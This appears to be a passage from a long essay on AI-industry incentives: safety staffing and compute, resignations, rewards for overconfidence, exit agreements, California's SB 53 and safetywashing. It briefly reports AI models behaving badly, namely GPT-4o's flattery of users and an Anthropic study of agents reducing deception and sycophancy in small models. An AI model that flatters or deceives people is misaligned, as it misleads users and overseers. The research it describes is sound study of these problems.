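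It also describes only one point in time. Mentat reports that three days after the column appeared, news broke that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during the year. To keep the same share of staff on safety, the company would have to nearly double its safety teams too.

### Job advertisements and papers

Job postings might show where a company is heading, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, warns in its study of them that they reveal little about a company's current staff. A team with 20 vacancies might be large and growing, or brand new. Epoch AI found that a recent increase in postings was concentrated in technical jobs helping customers use AI. OpenAI also had 21 openings related to designing its own chips.

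An anonymous tally, *What frontier AI labs*, lists six safety and alignment jobs at Google DeepMind. Its percentages imply about 67 openings in all, of which safety makes up about 9%. Two or three new safety advertisements would change that share noticeably, and some safety work probably appears under other headings.

The trend in research papers is more hopeful. Safety's share of accepted papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to read every title and abstract. The 2026 figure covers only the two conferences held so far. University researchers write many of these papers, so the trend is weak evidence of how companies spend their money. But it weakens the claim that only capability work brings prestige in the field, since a young researcher can now build a career on safety papers much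 more easily than in 2019.

The companies' own papers are a less reliable guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measured safety's share of their publications but warned that this share may have little to do with their real effort. Companies have reason to publish safety methods, because doing so improves their reputation, and to hide capability methods, because competitors could copy them. If a company did ten capability projects for every safety project, but published all of its safety projects and only a tenth of its capability projects, its publications would look evenly balanced.

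### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Safety researchers also need computing power. To find out whether a new training method makes a model more honest, they have to train a model with it, using chips that could otherwise train the next product or serve customers. Even a large safety team can test few of its ideas if it has few chips.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

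The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the normal rate in Anthropic's example, one fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two, so the team's share would shrink even if OpenAI kept its promise.

In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had not done so. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never came close to getting 20%. Leike resigned that month, saying that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company.

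Fortune's sources were anonymous, and the promise was worded unclearly enough to leave room for argument about what OpenAI owed. But Leike, who had led the team that was supposed to get the chips, complained publicly, and his complaint supports the sources' account. The case fits the model well. OpenAI had given hard-to-measure work its own team, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, but the team then had to compete for chips with colleagues whose results were easier to see. Still, this is only one team at one company, so it can't show how the industry divides its computing power, and OpenAI had other people working on safety.

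### When worried people leave

Resignations, like hiring and pay, affect who works at a company, and they can change the average opinion there even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 20 think there is a 30% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and 80 think the chance is 5%. The average estimate is 10%. If half the worried employees leave, the average among the remaining 90 falls to 7.8%. If the company replaces them with ten people who share the majority's view, the average falls to 7.5%, and fewer people are left to argue for delay when the company discusses a launch.

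Several well-publicised departures in 2026 look like examples of this. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, including Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Tech Brew saw ethical concerns as the link between the departures, but noted that the reasons varied.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention, and his announcement received over 115 million views. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to PBS, he said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have owned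 any of his shares there. He therefore had no financial reason to raise Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Coxon's evidence about Anthropic supports the claim that AI companies are under pressure to race, but it is milder than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he worried about what it would do later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he had worked for.

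Two safety researchers announced moves to METR, an outside evaluator, at around the same time. Joe Benton had led Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studied how people could supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety", because falling behind would do a company too much harm. Liu (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team and turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. Engels puts the chance of losing control of AI above 20%.

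These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but a few resignations can't establish a trend. If 10% of the 373 people in Olson's count changed jobs each year for ordinary reasons, about 37 would leave even if none were worried. To detect selection by exit, a researcher would need to know how worried all employees were and compare how often worried and unworried employees left. Nobody has published such figures. News coverage also favours dramatic resignations, while people who leave quietly may have signed agreements not to criticise their former employer.

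Many worried people also stay. Benton writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building. His former manager at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and still works there. Benton says that if these people leave, less conscientious people may take their place, but if they stay, they may take part in something very harmful. People who are equally worried can therefore make opposite choices.

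Some people who resign continue to work on safety elsewhere. Benton and Engels went to METR, which can publish its findings within the limits of its agreements with the companies. They bring METR knowledge of how Anthropic and Google DeepMind work, but they can no longer object in those companies' internal meetings. Whether their move makes AI safer depends on how much the companies listen to METR, and the Belfer Center's count of unanswered findings is discouraging.

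### Safety as a way to recruit

A reputation for safety can also attract staff. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had drawn other leading engineers. If many talented people want to work for a careful company, one that neglects safety will have to pay them more or do without them. Amodei's Race to the Top relies on the same mechanism, with rivals copying a company's responsible practices to compete for recruits.

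Figures from the data company Zeki, reported in Fortune (2026), are consistent with this account. They show how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Period | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |

Growth explains some of Anthropic's large lead in hires per departure. If two companies each have 1,000 researchers and each lose 50 in a year, their staff are equally likely to leave. But if one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 100, the first has 22 hires per departure and the second has 2. A fast-growing company whose shares are rising would also attract people who don't care about safety.

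Of the people who left Google DeepMind over the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta has no special reputation for safety but took nearly as many as Anthropic. Some researchers probably choose an employer for its caution, but others clearly choose for different reasons.

Recruiting could also sort people between companies without changing the industry as a whole. If the most worried researchers gather at Anthropic, it becomes more careful and the companies they left become less so. Liu reports that Coxon saw something like this. His impression was that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but felt they had to develop the technology first because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly. In a race, the total risk then depends largely on the less careful companies.

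### People who do both kinds of work

Some staff move between safety and capability work. Lilian Weng led safety work at OpenAI before she co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), she was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who ran the OpenAI team responsible for catastrophic risks, gave up that job in 2025 and became an intern at the company to go back to building things.

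It may be better to have someone who knows what can go wrong working on recursive self-improvement, one of the most dangerous areas of AI research, though a critic could count both cases as losses to safety. Skills also carry over between safety and capability work. For example, training on human feedback needs much the same engineering as other kinds of training. When a method serves both purposes, an employer can reward work on it according to its visible effect on the product and get some safety as well. In the multitask model, if doing one task makes the other easier, the best bonus for the measured task goes up, and the unmeasured task benefits too. Safety work that customers never notice gains much less and could still be short of people.

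### Pressure from staff

The shortage of skilled staff that drives up pay also gives employees power over their employers. Brookings argues that losing key people could be fatal to an AI company, so employees can demand things that workers elsewhere can't. They have opposed military contracts, asked the US financial regulator to investigate their own company and called for better whistleblower protection. The 1,200 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* used the same power when they asked for ways to slow AI down.

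Staff may use their power for ends other than safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. Many of them owned shares that would have lost much of their value in a mass departure. The episode shows how much power staff can have when they profit from their employer's growth, whereas asking for a slowdown would often cost them money.

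Brookings also concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because executives control the budgets and can replace people who resign. Some contracts also weaken the threat to leave. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was said to bar some researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months. A researcher who has to sit out a year in such a fast-moving field loses a lot by resigning in protest.

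Employees can also leave to start a more careful company, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. This gives worried researchers another place to work, but it also adds a competitor. In Gan's model, a fourth racing company makes catastrophe more likely, though the model leaves out any benefit from the newcomer's caution. A careful newcomer would have to change how the others behave to make up for the speed it adds to the race.

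### AI agents as safety researchers

AI could ease the shortage of safety researchers by doing some of their work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this works on larger models, a company could greatly expand its safety research without hiring anyone, and some of its capability work would also improve safety.

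The agents' success depended on having something to measure. An agent can try a method, check the score and try again, as a capability researcher does with a benchmark. Deciding which problems deserve attention is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

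In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it. Agents may therefore progress quickly on safety problems that are already defined and measured, but leave the rest to a small number of human researchers.

If agents do take over much of the work, computing power will matter more and headcounts less. Every chip that runs a safety agent could run a capability agent instead, so managers will face a much larger version of the choice OpenAI faced in 2023. Gan assumes that companies normally use 5% of their computing power for safety. At that share, a company running 10,000 agents that each need the same amount of computing power could put only 500 of them on safety work, however many safety researchers it employed.

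## Why confidence is rewarded more than caution

Managers decide how much computing power to give safety work based partly on how dangerous they think their models are. Critics say the industry favours people who think the danger is small or feel sure they can handle it. Audiences tend to trust a confident speaker. If any one of several companies can release a risky model, the most optimistic company in effect decides for all of them. People who have given years to a company also have strong motives to believe it ought to win.

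### How audiences judge confidence

In psychology, the "confidence heuristic" is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of competence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it by asking college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks she gave a 70% chance rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and made more extreme judgments. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Her confidence made them think she knew more, and in the third experiment it also affected how many of her judgments they believed were right.

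Confident people also gain status more easily in groups, according to research by Anderson and colleagues (2012) cited in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013). If AI companies work the same way, someone who says a model is ready may gain status faster than an equally able colleague who says she isn't sure.

Competition makes people sound even more certain. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* describes experiments in which people tried to sell advice. They were overconfident even when each had a customer to themselves, and their overconfidence helped them sell. They became more overconfident when they had to compete.

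Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reposts a press account of what seems to be the same research. Customers guessed people's weights and could see how confident each adviser was before choosing one. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers grew more precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when customers could only take or leave a single adviser. The escalation resembles the race models, with each seller overstating a little more because the others do.

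### When errors come to light

Overconfidence can also backfire. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues asked 48 students to read one of four versions of a court transcript. According to Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted to doubts, as long as neither made a mistake. In half the versions, the witness said a thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said, and students then found the confident witness less credible. An uncertain prosecution witness who made this mistake was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none. A second study, in which 103 people judged two witnesses to a car accident, found the same pattern.

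Sah and her colleagues looked at what happens when errors are harder to see. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who were wrong.

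In the second study, participants either couldn't find out how accurate their adviser was or had to pay to do so. They followed confident advisers whether or not the advice was good, and the more confident the adviser was, the less interested they were in buying the adviser's record.

A customer can test a claim about an AI model's coding ability in an afternoon, and OpenAI's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. A claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is much harder to check. Suppose a company puts the risk at 1% a year, a critic puts it at 10%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95% if the company is right and 59% if the critic is. After five such years, the observer should still give the company only a 62% chance of being right. If the critic is right, there is a 41% chance of a catastrophe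 within five years, and the company's error would become obvious only once it happened.

Caution is hard to vindicate, because nobody sees the accident it prevented. Near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, give some feedback before an accident happens. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that large amounts of practice with immediate, clear feedback reduce overconfidence, but real life seldom provides such practice. Police officers, for example, become more confident with experience that they can spot a lie.

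A confident speaker may lose little credibility even after a visible error. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depends on whether speakers had good reason to believe what they said, so a company may keep its reputation by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the problem. In the weight-guessing market that Crossing Wall Street describes, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. That conflicts somewhat with the courtroom results, perhaps because several confident sellers were competing for the customers' attention.

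These experiments mostly used students and small prizes. An investor with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake has a strong incentive to examine a company's claims and can hire experts to do it. But investors mainly want to know whether the product will sell, and checking that doesn't tell them much about rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

### When one optimist is enough

Optimists can have too much influence even if no audience rewards them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, gives the example of a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. All of them may want what is best for the world, but any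 one of them can act for the whole group, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic.

Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would do more harm than good, with a true value to the world of −1. A company can't observe this value, so it relies on an estimate that is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The company releases the model if its estimate is above zero, which happens 16% of the time, when the estimate is more than one standard deviation too high. If five companies could each release such a model and their errors are independent, there is about a 42% chance (0.84⁵) that all five hold back and a 58% chance that at least one releases its model. On average, the highest of the five estimates is slightly above zero.

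The companies could correct for this if each released the model only when its own estimate was above 0.83. The chance of a harmful release would then return to 16%. The public would lose little, because at least one company would still release a model truly worth +1 more than 98% of the time. But if just one company raised its standard, the chance of a harmful release would fall only from 58% to 52%, and a competitor would often release a good model before that company did. Bostrom and his co-authors ask each person to treat other people's restraint as evidence against acting, which is easier for scientists with a common goal than for companies competing for customers.

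Real companies don't make independent errors, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. If shared errors accounted for half the variance in each company's estimate, the chance of at least one harmful release would be 41%. If all their errors were shared, it would be 16% regardless of the number of companies.

The curse also applies best to releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but releasing it first can still change competitors' decisions, because they can then use the marginal risk argument.

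Such errors are also a reason not to give every doubter a veto. If any one of five reviewers could block a release worth +1, and each made the same kind of errors, at least one would block it 58% of the time.

### Anthropic's reasons for staying ahead

Companies can also become optimistic through motivated reasoning, accepting arguments more readily because they want the conclusions to be true. Shaya Zarkesh (2026) describes how this might happen at Anthropic in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before he published the letter in late November.

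Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere, and that its leaders and staff mostly still are. He argues that believing Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, as he once did, gives people an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety to keep that lead. By his account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capability work at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also points out that it dropped its promise to pause and abandoned a plan to stop offering zero data retention, under which a company doesn't store what its customers send.

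The belief that AI will be safer if Anthropic leads gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors. Suppose, hypothetically, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic leads and 20% if another company does, and that racing raises Anthropic's chance of leading from 25% to 50%. Racing then reduces the overall risk from 17.5% to 15%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points, minus whatever danger the extra speed adds. If Anthropic decided that its competitors were almost as careful as itself, with a risk of 12% instead of 20%, the gain would shrink to half a point, and a small amount of added danger would make racing a mistake. If several companies each consider themselves the careful one, they will all race for the same reason.

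Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race and made cooperation harder with both its American competitors and China. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), which credits Business Insider.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but lists several points in its favour. Commercial success helps a company influence policy. Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, much as Amodei's Race to the Top predicts, and CA23 considers Anthropic's models clearly better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary use. There are also very few other fully worked-out plans for getting through the development of advanced AI safely.

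Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, precedents for openness and work on regulation. He also praises its recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many capability researchers to safety work.

CA23's main practical worry is that Anthropic's plan depends on having a lead. As CA23 describes it, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for alignment research before going further. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one would do it more safely than others. But So8res argues that anyone who makes that choice has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that force it.

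Motivated reasoning is very hard to prove from the outside, because a company that was right about its competitors would make many of the same decisions. The shifts in strategy that Zarkesh lists were all towards more speed, as one would expect if the wish to lead partly drove them, but the delayed training run went the other way. Zarkesh may be biased too, since people who give up a good job like to think they were right to leave. He writes that it was unsettling to consider that work he was proud of had done harm, and that he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

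Zarkesh is also suspicious of OpenAI's motives, though less so. On 22 November, OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", because competitors guard such figures closely and had not promised to publish theirs. But he adds that OpenAI may think a speed limit based on this measure would favour it over its competitors.

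### Were the optimists right?

Confident people deserve to be rewarded if they turn out to be right, and on AI progress they largely did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

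| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
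| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

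The leaders do worse under a stricter standard. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted four of its five settled predictions as misses. Among them, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, all by the end of 2025. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also marks a prediction as wrong if it comes true late, while Todd considers how late. A leader whose predicted dates are usually six months too early would miss nearly every deadline but still be a better guide than a forecaster whose dates are decades too late.

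AI executives have earned some of their credibility on capability, but this doesn't make them reliable about safety. They see unreleased models before anyone else does, and they can extend trends in benchmark scores. They have no similar trend for estimating the chance of a rare disaster. An executive could be right that next year's model will do a month's work unaided and wrong that the company will notice if the model misbehaves. An audience may not distinguish between the two kinds of claim, particularly if it can check only the one about capability.

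Faster progress also makes confidence about safety harder to justify, because safety researchers have less time than most people expected. Some of the people who predicted rapid progress also warned about it. Todd considers *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes how a race could end in disaster, one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

### Whether warnings are good for business

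Some sceptics argue the opposite, that AI companies profit from sounding worried. A warning that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. When OpenAI declared Astra its first model rated Critical for hacking, a bank's head of security could have taken the warning as a reason to buy it. Anthropic's announcement that it had crossed its threshold for automated research appeared in a filing that potential investors would read.

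The charge that AI companies issue warnings to help sales is plausible for vague warnings, but less so for the most alarming ones. So8res reports that in September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and that Amodei changed the subject. An executive who thought such fears helped sales would have welcomed the question. Commercial motives also can't easily explain warnings from people who have just resigned, or a company's decision to delay its own training run. A company might still gain from expressing both worry and confidence, by saying that the danger is real and that it is the right company to handle the problem.

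Anthropic talks about danger a great deal, and by Todd's figures it was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026. Its warnings haven't driven customers away, but that doesn't show they helped, because the quality of its models could explain the revenue. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* describes inflated valuations across the industry and widespread "AI washing", in which businesses exaggerate their use of AI. That suggests investors pay for claims about what AI can do, which is evidence that they reward confidence, but it doesn't show whether warnings raise or lower a company's value.

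To measure how a warning affects a company's value, a researcher would have to compare the value just before and just after the warning, with no new product announced at the same time. This is nearly impossible for a private company, whose value becomes public only when it raises money, and funding rounds are often months apart. Faisal describes Anthropic as newly public, so its share price could allow this comparison. One warning wouldn't be enough, since share prices move every day for many reasons. A warning that reveals a more capable model could also raise the price even if investors disliked the risk.

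## Who controls what the public learns

Outsiders have to judge a company's confidence by what they know about its models, and most of that information comes from the company. Suppose a researcher at an AI company discovers that a safety filter misses one dangerous request in ten. Several people can block or soften the finding before a customer or a legislator hears about it, and each has an ordinary reason to do so.

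| Step | Who can stop or change the finding | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher notices a problem | The researcher, by keeping quiet | Job, shares and colleagues' goodwill |
| Managers and lawyers review it | Managers, by asking for more tests; lawyers, by cutting details | A launch on schedule and fewer lawsuits |
| The company decides what to publish | Executives and communications staff | Sales, trade secrets and good relations with governments |
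| An outside evaluator reviews it | The company, through its contract; the evaluator, through caution | Confidentiality for the company, future access for the evaluator |
| Legislators and the public interpret it | The company, its investors and its critics, through lobbying and advertising | Laws they prefer |

Much of the bad news can be lost along this chain without anyone lying. If four steps in a row each let through 80% of it, only 41% gets out (0.8⁴), and everyone involved can truthfully say they held back very little.

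### Exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

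The ban on mentioning the agreement mattered as well as the money, because people who don't know that former employees have promised not to criticise a company may mistake their silence for contentment.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that contained the provision. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released them from the ban on criticism except where the company had also promised not to criticize them. Even if OpenAI never took back any shares, the threat could have kept people quiet, and there is little way to tell from Altman's reply how many.

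Former employees can tell the public things that a company has not disclosed. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, only about 16 remained. He described people "sort of individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout. The figures are his own estimate, but OpenAI had published nothing that would have let an outsider make a better one.

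Anthropic had used similar terms to OpenAI's. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. He said Anthropic was removing them and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter that criticized confidentiality agreements and called for "a right to warn". They asked companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed. This last request was the boldest, because it would let an employee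 decide when the public should learn a company secret. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, since it mainly protects people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

### What employees may say now

Anthropic has since promised, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If an agreement does contain such a term, the term can't stop the person from raising safety concerns or disclosing that it exists. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously to a choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The board receives a summary of these reports every quarter.

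The promise covers criticism but not confidential information. A former employee could say publicly that Anthropic's monitoring is weak, but could still breach their contract by revealing the test result that proves it. A company can answer unsupported criticism much more easily than criticism backed by a test result. The promise is also part of a voluntary policy that the board can change, though Anthropic has to publish any change by the day it takes effect.

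OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 safety index found that no other company it assessed had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements. When the index came out, outsiders couldn't read the equivalent policies at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so they couldn't tell how much protection employees there had beyond what the law provides.

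### California's whistleblower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives some protection to staff at all these companies. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on progress.

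The protection is narrower than what the open letter asked for. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, but not an ordinary engineer who happens to find a problem, and it doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

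The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably not have met that standard. A very short test of a dangerous model might meet it if the test broke the company's own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so an employee who sees the company ignore it can report a breach of the law. The protection therefore depends on how specific the framework is. If the company has promised at least four weeks of testing, a tester can report a definite breach when testing stops after one week, but if it has promised only "appropriate" testing, she has only her opinion that one week was too short.

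### Research that companies don't publish

Managers can also keep bad news from the public by not commissioning research or by withholding the results. The best-known allegations concern OpenAI's economic research. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Wired reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing unwelcome findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who later joined METR. In a farewell message quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

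OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened its research on how AI is used and how it affects society. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and "take agency for outcomes". A university economist can publish a forecast of job losses and leave the remedy to others, but Kwon seems to want a company that causes the losses to offer a solution as well. That view of a company's duty is defensible, but it also gives managers a respectable reason to delay any finding for which they have no solution.

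More specific claims rest on weaker evidence. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, discusses an article in which several anonymous people said that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political work, had killed or sidelined studies of the gender gap and urban-rural divide in ChatGPT use, how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions, AI's effects on the environment, and long-run economic forecasts. Saunders notes that this was the article's only anonymously sourced claim. The part about the gender gap is hard to reconcile with *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI's economists, including Cunningham, which found that the gap had largely closed. Either the subject was never off limits, or it became easier to publish on once the findings were favorable.

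None of this research is narrowly about safety, but safety findings can meet the same obstacles. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's team on readiness for AGI until October 2024, when the company broke up the team and moved the team's economic researchers elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024). He thought it reasonable for a company to place some limits on what its researchers publish, but wrote when he left that OpenAI's limits had become too much for him.

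Economic theory suggests that sellers can't hide poor quality by staying silent. Milgrom argued in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who could prove a product's quality but doesn't. The seller with the best product therefore discloses its quality, the next best has to do the same to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on. But this works only if buyers know that the seller has the information.

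Suppose that 30% of AI models have a serious flaw that a certain test would reveal, and that a company publishes only good results. If everyone knows the company always runs the test, they can infer the flaw from its silence. If outsiders think there is a 60% chance that it ran the test, silence raises their estimate of a flaw only from 30% to 52%. If they think the chance was 20%, their estimate rises to 35%. A company with bad news therefore benefits when outsiders can't tell whether a study exists, and if managers stop a project before it starts, there is no missing result for anyone to notice. A law that requires a test, or a promise to mark every deletion in a document, makes silence much more revealing.

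### Safety scores that rise by themselves

A company can also publish a lot about safety while telling the public little. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) checked whether popular safety tests measure anything other than a model's capability. The researchers collected dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests and combined them statistically into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely the results of each safety test followed that score.

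Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. These included tests of a model's knowledge of ethics and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Other scores, such as those on some tests of bias, did not follow capability. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as progress on safety "safetywashing", and propose that safety researchers concentrate on measures that don't improve simply because models become more capable.

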